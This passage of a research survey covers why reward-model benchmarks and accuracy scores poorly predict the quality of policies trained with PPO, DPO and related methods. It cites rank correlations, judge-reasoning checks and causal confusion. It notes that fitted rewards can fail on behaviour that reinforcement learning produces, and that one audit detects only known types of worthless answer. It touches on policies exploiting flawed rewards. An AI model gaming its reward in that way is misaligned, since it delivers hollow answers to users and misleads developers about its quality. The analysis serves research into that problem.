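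Other benchmarks have been worse at predicting results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that the rankings of personalised reward models on two earlier tests barely matched the results after PPO, with rank correlations of 0.03 and 0.14, compared with 0.37 for its own test. *R-Align* (2026) finds that the share of a judge's verdicts that are correct only weakly predicts the quality of the trained policy. A measure that also checks the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. This is consistent with causal confusion, in which a reward gets the comparisons right for the wrong reasons.

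The accuracy of an implicit reward is also a poor predictor of policy quality. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, accuracy had little or no relation to quality among policies trained with DPO or SLiC. The relation was weak among policies trained with IPO, and appeared only because larger models had both higher accuracy and better policies.

How accurate a fitted reward appears also depends on the behaviour used to test it. Tien's group found that, on the original trajectories, rewards fitted to noisy judgements appeared closer to the true reward than those fitted to perfect judgements, but they were further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning then produced. Developers may therefore have to train a trial policy on a reward before they can test it where it is most likely to fail. The audit by Lyu's group needed only the starting policy, but it could check only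 for types of worthless answer that researchers already knew about.
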